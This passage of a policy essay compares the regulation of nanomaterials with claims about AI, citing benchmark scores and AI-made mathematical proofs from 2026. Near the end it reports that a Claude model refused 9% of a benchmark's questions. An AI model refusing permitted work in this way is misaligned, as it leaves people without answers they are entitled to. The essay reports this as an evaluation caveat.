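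The agency then went further and treated each company's nanotube as a separate substance, so a manufacturer had to supply its own safety data instead of relying on a competitor's. EPA allowed limited sales under orders that restricted production and releases into the environment. Companies could avoid some of these requirements by showing that their process exposed neither workers nor the environment. The rules that followed were equally piecemeal. EPA's *Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes and Single-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rules* (2010) covered just two substances, and EPA then issued another rule, *Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes; Significant New Use Rule* (2011).

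Some legal scholars called this an "unsustainable path". Klaessig replies that they overlooked the exemptions, and that most of the work fell on the manufacturers, not EPA. That work would still have been hard on a start-up with only one nanotube product. The experiments on mice are a better defence of the agency's approach, since a safety test on one company's short, tangled tubes would reveal little about another's long, straight ones.

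Klaessig saw this from the manufacturers' side. His mechanism is plausible, but it applies only where regulators reason by comparison and the law treats the material as new. EPA concluded that size alone did not give it grounds to re-examine carbon black or silver, which were already on the inventory. A promise of novelty makes less difference at FDA, where every new drug must go through its own trials. Reviewers would not have been much reassured even if nobody had called nanotubes unique, because the closest comparison for a long, durable fibre was asbestos.

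### Should size define a nanomaterial?

Andrew Maynard, who later defended nanotechnology's overall safety record, was one of the strongest critics of the European definition. He had supported a legal definition in the mid-2000s but had changed his mind by April 2011, when he wrote Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials*.

Maynard agreed that size affects risk, but he objected that it does so all the way from tens of micrometres, where particles first become small enough to enter the body, down to a few nanometres. Different kinds of harm appear at different sizes, and toxicologists had found no rule specific to the nanoscale. Quartz dust supports his point, since particles of a few micrometres, far too large to count as nanomaterials, have killed many miners and stonecutters. Maynard was also alarmed that a Commission official had called the definition a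 policy decision. He thought the Commission's scientific advisers had strained to justify a definition when their own findings gave little reason to have one.

He repeated the argument that July in *Nature*, under the title "Don't define nanomaterials". *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials* (Bergeson, 2011) summarises the article's proposal that regulators keep a list of nine or ten attributes, including size and surface area, and act when a material reaches certain values for them.

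Hermann Stamm of the Joint Research Centre replied in the same journal in August that a definition was "urgently needed". According to NANOTEC's *Risk Factors*, his main reason was that a definition should pick out a class of materials for attention, "whether they are benign or hazardous". Stamm accepted that nanomaterials vary, but said they all have structures at the nanoscale that modify their other properties. He was defending his own institution's work, since the Joint Research Centre (2010) had recommended size as the only defining property. A question-and-answer page on EUbusiness makes the related point that no particular law has to apply to everything the definition covers.

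Maynard had the stronger scientific argument, but his alternative had a practical flaw. A regulator using his list of ten attributes would need to know all ten before deciding whether to ask the manufacturer about a material. A company can usually determine size, however imperfectly, before anyone has tested for toxicity. FDA took a middle position, treating size alone as a sign that a material might deserve a closer look and the material's actual properties as more relevant to the decision that follows.

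How much a poor proxy matters depends on what the rule does to the materials it catches. A company whose harmless powder crosses EPA's threshold has to fill in a form. Under a European cosmetics law, the company would have to print the word "nano" on the packet, which some customers will read as a warning. No government banned everything below 100 nanometres, which would have been much worse than either requirement.

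### The complaint that the rules were too weak

Campaigners thought regulators were doing far too little. Kimbrell made their case in 2009 in *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials*. He was a lawyer for the International Center for Technology Assessment, an American campaign group that had petitioned the FDA and the EPA for stricter rules. More than 70 organisations had signed the principles he defended, under which regulators would treat every nanomaterial as a new substance and manufacturers would have to prove their products safe before selling them.

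Kimbrell had good evidence against voluntary schemes. Britain's scheme received 11 submissions in two years, and Denmark's received too few to be worth analysing. In the American programme, only four companies initially offered to do new tests. Kimbrell quotes a consultant who told a conference of food and drug lawyers in 2009, "Don't test yourself out of a product." The advice made commercial sense under TSCA, because EPA had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could restrict it, and a company that did no tests gave the agency no evidence to use. EPA had spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, but a court struck most of it down.

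He also objected to thresholds based on weight. EPA could exempt a new chemical from full notification if a company made no more than 10,000 kilograms of it a year. That is a small amount of solvent, but it would have been up to 4% of the world's carbon nanotubes by the estimate Klaessig cites. He thought TSCA's gap for materials already on the inventory turned a weak law into a useless one for nanotechnology.

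Kimbrell and Maynard agreed on more of the science than their conclusions suggest. Kimbrell counted at least 16 factors that might affect a nanomaterial's toxicity, including size. Maynard saw this sort of complexity as a reason to give up "nanomaterial" as a category, while Kimbrell saw it as a reason to distrust each nanomaterial until it had passed its own tests.

Later research does not support that second conclusion, since it points to long, stiff fibres and not to nanomaterials in general. When Kimbrell argued that existing laws were inadequate, he also relied in part on promoters' forecasts, including one of molecular nanosystems by about 2015. His criticisms of TSCA have held up better. Congress amended the act in 2016, and EPA must now rule on the safety of each new chemical before a company can start making it.

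### Titanium dioxide

The EU took two measures on titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, paper, toys and pills. One covered dust, and the other covered food, including the many European sweets and sauces that contained the pigment until 2022. Neither applied only to nanoparticles, although people sometimes cite them as an example of nanotechnology rules going too far.

The food ban came closer to its target. The European Food Safety Authority applied its guidance on nanoparticles in its 2021 assessment of titanium dioxide, but it could not find a particle size above which the concern about DNA damage disappeared, so the ban covers the whole additive. A ban on only titanium dioxide "nanomaterial" might have achieved nothing, because fewer than half the particles in the food colouring were below 100 nanometres and the colouring would have fallen outside the EU's definition.

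It is harder to say whether the ban was too strict, because reviewers outside the EU interpreted the evidence differently. The colouring only made food look whiter or brighter, so consumers lost little, though manufacturers had to change their recipes. The EU let drug companies keep using it in pills, because replacing it there might have caused shortages.

The second measure was a cancer warning for people who might inhale the powder. ANSES proposed in 2016 that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee preferred a weaker category, suspected carcinogen, and the Commission adopted that in 2019. The classification applied to powders in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres across or smaller. Ten micrometres is 100 times the usual upper limit for a nanomaterial, so a powder with no nanoparticles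 could have needed the warning.

Manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged the classification in court, and the case depended on a study of rats that had breathed large amounts of titanium dioxide. Enough of any dust can overwhelm a rat's lungs, and tumours may then come from the overload rather than from anything particular to the substance. To judge whether that had happened, the risk committee had to estimate how much space the dust took up in the lungs. It used the density of solid titanium dioxide, but the particles in the study were nanoscale and had clumped together with gaps between them. If half of each clump is empty space, the dust fills twice as much of the lung as the committee's method would suggest.

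The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 because the Commission had made a "manifest error" in relying on the study. France and the Commission appealed, arguing in part that the judges had exceeded their role (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). In February 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the higher court, recommended restoring the classification, according to Mondaq.

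The higher court did not follow that advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of 1 August, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), gives a rather narrow reason. The judges agreed with the appellants that the General Court should not have decided for itself which density was appropriate, because that was a scientific question. But they held that the risk committee had not considered everything relevant when it assessed the study, and that this was enough to annul the classification. The ruling does not establish that the dust is safe to breathe. It also leaves open whether a danger that might come from breathing too much of any dust can count as a property of titanium dioxide.

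A third European rule on titanium dioxide, which gets much less attention, does target nanoparticles. The cosmetics law allows nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen creams but not in products people might inhale, such as sprays. This protects the lungs, which are much more vulnerable than healthy skin, and keeps the useful creams on sale.

### Target, weight and timing

EPA's nanotube reviews were the best targeted of the American measures. They covered the material toxicologists had most reason to worry about, and they began around the time of the first strong evidence of harm in animals. Whether the burden on firms was proportionate is more debatable, since a small firm might have to pay for tests on a product that turned out to be harmless.

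The agency's reporting rule is less well targeted. It can miss a powder made up mostly of nanoparticles, and its coverage depends on why a manufacturer made the particles small, which doesn't affect how harmful they are to the lungs. The rule was probably also too lenient, since it requires no new tests and few companies have reported anything. It took effect years after many of the products had gone on sale.

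The REACH rules on nanoforms use a crude definition to start a more careful inquiry. Because the safety data must fit the size, shape and surface of the particles, the rules can distinguish a long nanotube from a short one. This adds to the burden on companies and may be too much for some small firms, but a company that makes less than a tonne a year doesn't have to register. The rules were certainly late, partly because, according to Klaessig, two industry associations objected to the chemicals agency's first attempt to introduce the idea of a nanoform and won a legal ruling on procedure.

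The word "nano" on a European label is poorly aimed if its purpose is to protect health, because it describes the ingredient's size, not its danger. It is easier to defend as information for people who want to avoid nanomaterials for any reason. The labelling rule for cosmetics at least uses a narrower definition than the general one. It covers only intentionally made particles that are insoluble or persist in the body, which excludes those that quickly dissolve and lose any effects of their size. The bans on particular cosmetic ingredients are better targeted, since a scientific committee examined each ingredient first, but they took fifteen years to arrive.

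The claim that the reaction to nanotechnology was costly and misdirected is therefore only partly true. Regulators chose a poor proxy, but they mostly used it to decide which companies should provide information. Their worst mistakes were usually asking for too little or asking too late. The nanomaterial rules therefore offer few examples to support a warning against hasty and heavy rules for AI.

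The largest gap was in the workplace, where the Royal Society's group had expected the most exposure. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health notes that the EU has no worker protection rules specific to nanomaterials. Employers have only their general duty to control dangerous substances. The EU has no limit on how much nanotube dust workers may breathe, even though face creams sold there are labelled if they contain nanoparticles. In the United States, the exposure limit for nanotubes is only a recommendation.

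## Whether inflated claims caused the reaction

Governments wrote rules for nanomaterials after promoters had made inflated claims about nanotechnology, but that order does not show that the claims caused the rules. Officials also feared a public revolt like the one against genetically modified (GM) crops. Toxicologists were reporting worrying results, and lawmakers, especially in Europe, were already rewriting laws on chemicals and consumer products. Each possible cause should have left different evidence.

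| Main cause | When rules should appear | What they should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims | Soon after the boldest claims, and mostly where promotion was loudest | The applications that people exaggerated most |
| Memory of GM crops | Early, before anyone has shown harm, and mostly in Europe | Food and other consumer products, often through labels |
| Toxicology results | After the results | The materials that harmed animals |
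| Laws already under revision | When each law comes up for revision | Whatever the old law covered badly |

The rules themselves don't look much like a response to inflated claims. The United States promoted nanotechnology at least as loudly as Europe, but European rules were more demanding. Most of the binding rules date from 2009 or later, when the word "nanotechnology" was losing its appeal. No law addressed assemblers, the subject of the boldest claims. Promoters also promised a great deal for computers, and chips became nanotechnology's largest market, but none of the main nanomaterial rules targets chips, because the transistors in them can't be inhaled. Nobody made comparable promises about PFAS, yet they drew a far costlier American reporting rule than nanomaterials did.

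Inflated claims seem to have mattered more at an earlier stage, when officials began to worry about safety. According to the historian McCray (2013), in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, few if any policymakers had raised environmental concerns when the NNI began, and less than 1% of its 2001 money went to the EPA. By 2003 the people running the programme could not ignore the subject. McCray attributes this change to popular culture, celebrity and activism, citing Joy's essay, which appeared as Congress was preparing to vote on the NNI, then Crichton's novel and ETC Group's *The Big Down*. He says these works were about hypothetical technologies and that the debate moved on to real materials only later.

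This may understate the role of laboratories. ETC Group's first call for a moratorium, which came before the novel and the report, cited a claim about research animals. Still, McCray's history supports a limited version of the fourth premise, in which inflated claims about risk drew attention to safety and more ordinary concerns then shaped the rules.

Inflated claims may also have led regulators to treat "nano" as a single category. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished his colleagues had worried less about the "ology" and more about finding the real dangers. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. One campaigner's regret is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the crude size thresholds that regulators chose and with Klaessig's view that promises of novelty made safety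 reviews harder.

### What research on hype can explain

Sociologists who study technological expectations treat promises as part of how a technology develops. A promise attracts money and allies, and once funders accept it, researchers have to work towards it. Roco's budget pitch is a good example. When results disappoint, funders may leave, and the damage can spread to other projects with the same name.

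Promises can also give conflicting impressions of risk. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, argued that nanotechnology's enthusiasts inconsistently called it both revolutionary and familiar. People could therefore have a reason to want new rules or be content with the old ones, depending on which description they believed.

The best-known model of hype is the "hype cycle", a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995, but it has held up poorly. In the model, expectations rise sharply after an early breakthrough, peak, and collapse into a "trough of disillusionment". They then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for.

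In 2016 the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual hype-cycle charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had even roughly followed the predicted curve, and over 50 had each appeared in only one year's chart. Academic studies have found similar problems. Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in 2013 and found that the hype took a different shape in each. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard studied fuel cells for buildings and found that press attention collapsed after the hype, but much of the development work continued.

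Nanotechnology fits the first half of the curve better than the second. Interest in the word never recovered, even as products that depend on the technology spread. Tracking the products instead of the word could make the curve fit, but a curve predicts very little if it fits only after the analyst has chosen what to measure.

Even a reliable hype cycle would not explain regulation, because it describes expectations and doesn't cover laws. Disappointed investors sell their shares or stop funding start-ups, but have no obvious reason to demand toxicity tests. Exaggeration is also too common to explain why some technologies meet fierce opposition and others don't. Berube (2011) recalls in *Decision Ethics and Emergent Technologies* that the head of America's Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1954 that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter".

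### The lesson of genetically modified crops

In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology research centre at Rice University, told Congress that nanotechnology had a high "wow index". She warned that public concerns could turn "wow into yuck and ultimately into bankrupt", and gave GM foods as an example. The phrase caught on. In 2005 an Intel executive told a Senate subcommittee that companies had sold GM organisms before paying enough attention to safety, and that the public's reaction had limited the organisms' commercial potential.

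The Intel executive took the story as a reason to study the risks sooner, while some scientists thought the main task was to educate the public. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott (2009) argued in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* that the EU had also treated GM foods unfairly. Breeders can make a crop resistant to weedkiller by genetic engineering, or by exposing it to radiation or chemicals and selecting useful mutants. Using radiation or chemicals is less precise and may cause many unknown mutations, but European law regulates genetic engineering far more strictly. Marchant and colleagues did not want regulators to penalise nanotechnology in the same way when an ordinary product could be just as risky.

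Marchant and colleagues saw Magic Nano as a sign that this was already happening. Interest in the injuries faded once the German government said the spray contained no nanotechnology, although the injuries were just as serious. But they also believed that the public would not trust nanotechnology without visible regulation, and they admitted that such rules might conflict with treating all products alike. A government that writes a special rule to reassure people may burden a harmless product.

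McCray thinks the analogy with genetic engineering was persuasive but historically weak. In *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2* (2013), he points out that genetic engineering had critics from the start, so it never went from "wow" to "yuck". Large agricultural companies prospered despite the protests. Unlike nanotubes, GM crops are also living things that farmers release into the environment and people eat.

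People also compared nanotechnology to things other than GM crops, and each comparison suggested a different policy. Those who compared nanotubes to asbestos wanted to protect workers. Congressman David Wu mentioned the 1963 treaty against open-air nuclear tests, which he described as essentially a ban on experiments. McCray and Eardley-Pryor note in *Take a Little Risk?* that both supporters and opponents of nanotechnology used past controversies to shape opinion and policy. Some of them may have chosen a policy first and found the analogy afterwards, so speeches about GM crops are weak evidence that the memory of GM crops caused the reaction to nanotechnology.

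Government spending is better evidence of what officials expected. In *Settling into the midstream?*, Bosso (2016) reviewed nearly 90 academic papers on nanotechnology governance and found repeated warnings about GM crops in the earliest ones. He sees the same worry in the 2003 nanotechnology act, which set aside money to study public attitudes and educate people about the field. In this respect, officials expected a repeat of the reaction to GM crops and acted early.

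Most of the binding rules came years later and have to be considered separately. The fight over GM crops had been fiercest in Europe, which already required labels on GM food. The memory of that fight could help explain why Europe also chose labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics and food. But Europeans had also lived through "mad cow" disease, when the British government assured people that infected cattle could not harm them and some people then died. The effect of GM crops is hard to separate from a wider distrust of official assurances.

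### Toxicology and existing law

A lack of toxicology results probably influenced the rules more than the results themselves. Most of the rules asked companies for information, which makes sense if regulators did not know which materials were harmful. Rules based on the results should have concentrated on long, stiff fibres. EPA's nanotube reviews roughly fit that pattern, but Berkeley acted before the 2008 mouse experiments, and the European definitions cover harmless particles along with dangerous ones.

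Scientists were a major source of the concern. *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2007) reported a survey in which scientists worried more than the public about unknown effects on health and the environment. With nuclear power and GM food, the public had been the more worried group. A study of American and British press coverage from 2000 to 2009 also found that the warnings came more from scientists than from environmental or consumer groups. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that excitable outsiders frightened the regulators.

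Bosso offers the best explanation for the form of the American rules. Most of the country's main environmental laws date from 1969 to 1976. Later court decisions, office routines and political stalemate made them hard to change, which political scientists call path dependence. Officials therefore fitted nanomaterials into categories written for ordinary chemicals.

EPA's treatment of two nanomaterials supports him. Promoters hyped both carbon nanotubes and nanoscale zinc oxide as nanotechnology, but EPA reviewed the safety of only the nanotubes. It counted them as new chemicals because they were not on the TSCA inventory, which Congress had ordered in 1976.

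Existing law shaped the timing in Europe too. In 2001, before nanomaterials were a prominent issue, the Commission had set out its plans for what became REACH. The cosmetics law of 2009 replaced a directive from 1976, and the nano labels for food and biocides came in general revisions of the laws on those products. Lawmakers who already had a bill open could add a provision on nanomaterials with little political difficulty. This explains why the rules arrived when they did, but not why anyone thought nanomaterials needed specific rules. Hype, the memory of GM crops and the Royal Society's warnings may all have contributed to that view.

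Bosso also argues that deep reform of such a system needs a perceived crisis. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* changed American pesticide policy, and the Three Mile Island accident changed attitudes to nuclear power. Nanotechnology never had an equivalent. In March 2010 AOL News published a series accusing the government of neglecting nanotechnology's dangers. Officials answered quickly, but the public hardly noticed.

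The 2016 reform of TSCA is an awkward exception to Bosso's argument. An earlier attempt to update the law collapsed after the 2010 election, but Congress passed the reform with surprising ease just as his paper was going to press. There had been no disaster. Chemical companies and their critics had both come to want a new law, partly because more nanomaterials were on the way. Bosso calls the changes relatively modest, which would fit his theory, but a duty to judge every new chemical before production is a substantial change. Agreement that builds slowly may sometimes lead to reform without a crisis.

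### What the public thought

Politicians could still have been responding to public fear, so the extent of that fear matters. In 2009 Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. Their university's announcement, *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009), reports that people who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by three to one. But 44% were unsure, which surprised the researchers. If everyone else had picked a side, about 42% would have seen more benefits and 14% more risks, so the undecided would have been the largest group.

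*Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011) reports that eleven of the surveys asked how much people knew about nanotechnology. Over half of all respondents said "nothing at all", though the share ranged from 25% to 71%. Opinions given in such surveys should be treated with caution, because people who have never considered a subject may make up an opinion when asked. Interviews and discussion groups suggested that many people applied their general belief that new technology is good for society.

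In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) tested whether learning more about nanotechnology would turn people against it. In December 2006, they surveyed 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology, while about 350 also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. Everyone then rated the balance of benefits and risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning a more favorable balance.

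In the group without the extra information, more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Of those who had heard more, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Those who had heard more were probably people who worry less about risks in general and take more interest in technology, which could explain the gap even if knowledge doesn't make people favourable. They were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and the internet, and learning about nanotechnology could hardly have caused that.

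The extra paragraphs barely changed the average, which was 2.65 with them and 2.66 without, but they pushed people with different values apart. Among people who favoured free markets and respect for authority, the average was 2.81 with the information and 2.65 without it. Among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, it was 2.57 with the information and 2.73 without it. The two groups hardly differed without the information, but were 0.24 points apart with it.

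That is a small gap on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers used a one-sided statistical test, which makes it easier to call a result significant. The informed group was also small once they divided it by values. The experiment is evidence that balanced information does not win everyone over, but it is weaker evidence that nanotechnology was about to become a bitter political issue. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), found no support for the hope that people would approve of nanotechnology as they became familiar with it.

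Neither group read inflated claims, which limits what the experiment can show about hype. An earlier telephone experiment, described in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010), comes closer to testing its effect. It gave each person one of ten descriptions of the technology, and the descriptions that mentioned only risks or only benefits changed how people weighed the two. Exaggeration could therefore have changed opinion if it had reached enough people. But Besley found that press coverage was sparse and found no evidence that the news media drove the debate.

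### Was a mass backlash possible?

The public's ignorance of nanotechnology did not by itself protect the field from a backlash. Europeans had turned against GM food without knowing much about genetics. In a 1996 survey, only about a third correctly rejected the statement that genetically modified tomatoes contain genes but ordinary ones do not.

Public support for nanotechnology was also shallow. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009) concluded in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* that Germans favoured the technology out of hope and fascination, and saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening images of it. One disaster might have supplied those images. Harthorn (2018) added that people barely distinguished one nanomaterial from another, so a scandal over one could have stigmatised them all.

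Food was the use of nanotechnology most likely to provoke public opposition. In a 2015 Australian survey, *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, 84.8% of the public agreed that nanotechnology in food posed a risk, compared with 55.4% of academics and 20% of people in business. About two thirds of the public saw some risk to health. People can think something is risky but still worthwhile, so these answers don't necessarily mean opposition. But they do show that the contented majority in earlier surveys was not permanent.

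Magic Nano came closest to testing whether the public would turn against nanotechnology. Newspapers around the world blamed nanotechnology, but no lasting backlash followed. The test was incomplete, because nobody died and the authorities soon cleared nanoparticles. A backlash was possible, but it probably needed a serious accident that investigators could trace to a nanomaterial.

### Did early engagement prevent it?

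Maynard and Sean Dudley explain the muted reaction more favorably. In The Conversation in 2023, they credit the NNI and others with early work to bring together researchers, companies, campaigners and policymakers, including many people with no expertise in nanotechnology. They believe this helped nanotechnology thrive, partly through the work of international bodies such as the OECD.

They thought AI was repeating the mistake that nanotechnology had avoided. They wrote that the White House was prioritising meetings with the heads of AI companies and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They advised AI developers and governments to consult "early and often" with people outside the field, who may not understand the technology in detail but can often judge its effects on their own lives and work.

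The rival view is that there was little to prevent. Pidgeon and colleagues report very low press coverage of the risks and no major accident up to 2011. They suggest that nanotechnology was an "attenuated hazard", one that attracts less concern than might be expected from its possible dangers. This explains why the public stayed calm even though most people had never attended a consultation or heard of nanotechnology. Companies may have helped by keeping quiet. In 2010 a committee of Britain's House of Lords criticised the food industry for secrecy about its nanotechnology research, which is nearly the opposite of what Maynard and Dudley recommend.

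Public engagement did not reliably calm the people who took part. Pidgeon and colleagues describe a review of 18 public discussion projects in Europe and North America. Several found that participants were positive about nanotechnology. Others found that participants distrusted government and industry and were ambivalent about the technology, and that learning more did not reduce their ambivalence. In France, protesters targeted the debates themselves. Pidgeon and colleagues ask whether researchers might create a worry by inviting people to discuss it.

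Maynard and Dudley have a stronger case if engagement worked mainly on organised groups. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund tried to stay involved in discussions of nanotechnology, in sharp contrast to the fight over biotechnology. The Environmental Defense Fund worked with the chemical company DuPont on a framework for managing the risks. Large campaign groups can turn a local problem into a national one, so keeping a few of them involved may have mattered more than reaching millions of uninterested people. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows what those groups would have done otherwise. Engagement also had aims besides preventing a backlash. Nerlich quotes the sociologist Brian Wynne, who insisted that early public engagement was "emphatically not" about predicting and managing a technology's impacts.

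### Evidence that would separate the causes

Drafting records would be the most useful evidence. If early versions of the nanomaterial clauses cited market forecasts or grey goo, inflated claims would be a more likely cause, while references to GM labels, animal studies or gaps in the old law would support the other explanations. Lawmakers do not always write down their real reasons, so historians would also need letters and interviews.

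Comparing countries could also help show whether inflated claims caused the reaction. Japan invested heavily in nanotechnology and its consumers were wary of GM food, yet it has relied largely on guidance and voluntary reporting for nanomaterials. This is some evidence that neither hype nor the memory of GM crops was enough to cause the reaction. The evidence would be stronger if more countries showed the same pattern after allowing for differences in their chemical laws.

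To test Maynard and Dudley's claim, researchers would have had to follow similar towns or campaign groups, only some of which took part in early consultations, for several years and compare how they responded to the same bad news. Nobody ran that study while nanotechnology was new, and it is too late to run it now.

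## How far claims about AI outrun what it has shown

The warning from nanotechnology applies to AI only if people are inflating claims about AI in the same way, and in late 2026 some people are. Forecasts of when AI would take over particular jobs have mostly been too early, and claims about its economic effect go well beyond the evidence. But claims about AI's ability in mathematics have understated it more often than they have overstated it. Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to judge, because the harm recorded so far neither confirms nor refutes them.

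### Test scores and theorems

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is one of the hardest in mathematics. Problems in its top level, Tier 4, can take a specialist several days. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

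The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Some of the errors had probably caused right answers to be marked wrong. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that one model scored roughly 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. Even if the 2025 score were doubled to account for the revision, the best result would still have risen from about 10% to 97.6% in fourteen months.

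OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, but the scores show no sign that this gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems the company could see and 55% of those it could not. Anthropic, a rival without this access, reached 88% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

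Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, have climbed almost as steeply. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, according to the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, which could search the web and run code. Those tools explain only a small part of the rise, since they raised an earlier Anthropic model's score from 56.8% to 64.7%, according to a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

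Benchmark questions usually have known answers, but in 2026 AI also settled questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that a computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines of code. In September Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that a research version of Anthropic's Claude had made a major improvement on earlier work towards the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. A proof of the hypothesis itself, made with AI, followed in November.

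In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another famous prize problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof. On 2 December Anthropic posted an AI-made counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

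A discovery can be important in theory and have little practical use. Computer scientists had long assumed that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes time that grows roughly with the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that cuts the time by about 1% (a factor of 1,000,000^0.0008), before counting any extra overhead.

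Mathematicians are nevertheless using these systems in ordinary research, and people who underestimated AI in mathematics have been further off than those who overestimated it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

### What a benchmark leaves out

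FrontierMath's grading program checks a model's final answer, often a single whole number, but not its reasoning. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, found that the models' solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Another contributor thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it.

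Unsolved problems are a stricter test, because a model has to produce the proof. In August 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important open problems associated with Erdős. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total solved to five and the cost to more than $220,000.

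So a model that could solve nearly all of Tier 4 failed on most of Bloom's problems, at least at that price. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These later solutions had no fixed budget, so they don't count as benchmark scores, but they show how quickly a statement about what AI cannot do may go out of date.

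Results also depend on how the testers connect the model to the problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score and a score of 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model carries only the notes it chooses to write from one step to the next. For the 99.9% score, the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps.

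Both scores are genuine. The standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other set-up is closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model. OpenAI mentioned the different settings in a footnote, but someone who read only the headline would not have learned that the score could fall by more than a third. ARC Prize also pointed out that success in its games does not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most jobs lack.

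A model may do better on material that resembles its training data. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from flaws less than three months old, and Astra scored 39%. Some of the drop may be due to harder problems, but 39% is still a better guide to how the model would handle a new flaw. It is also a real improvement over OpenAI's previous model, which scored 5.5% on the second test.

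The gap is easiest to see in ordinary programming. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%, so about half of its work was not good enough. More computing power did not always help, since the model scored lower at its highest setting, where the average task cost $44.70, than at a cheaper one.

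A claim that AI "can" do something is incomplete without the conditions, the time, the price and the failure rate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 for intelligence, but finds that it takes about 44 minutes and $26.54 to complete one task in the index. Some models also refuse questions that look dangerous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier Fable model refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing on other tests fell sharply when testers counted refusals as failures.

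### Forecasts with dates

A forecast can be wrong about when a technology will arrive or about what it will involve. The difference matters for regulation because a lawmaker who expects the technology too early may act too soon, while one who misunderstands it may regulate the wrong thing.

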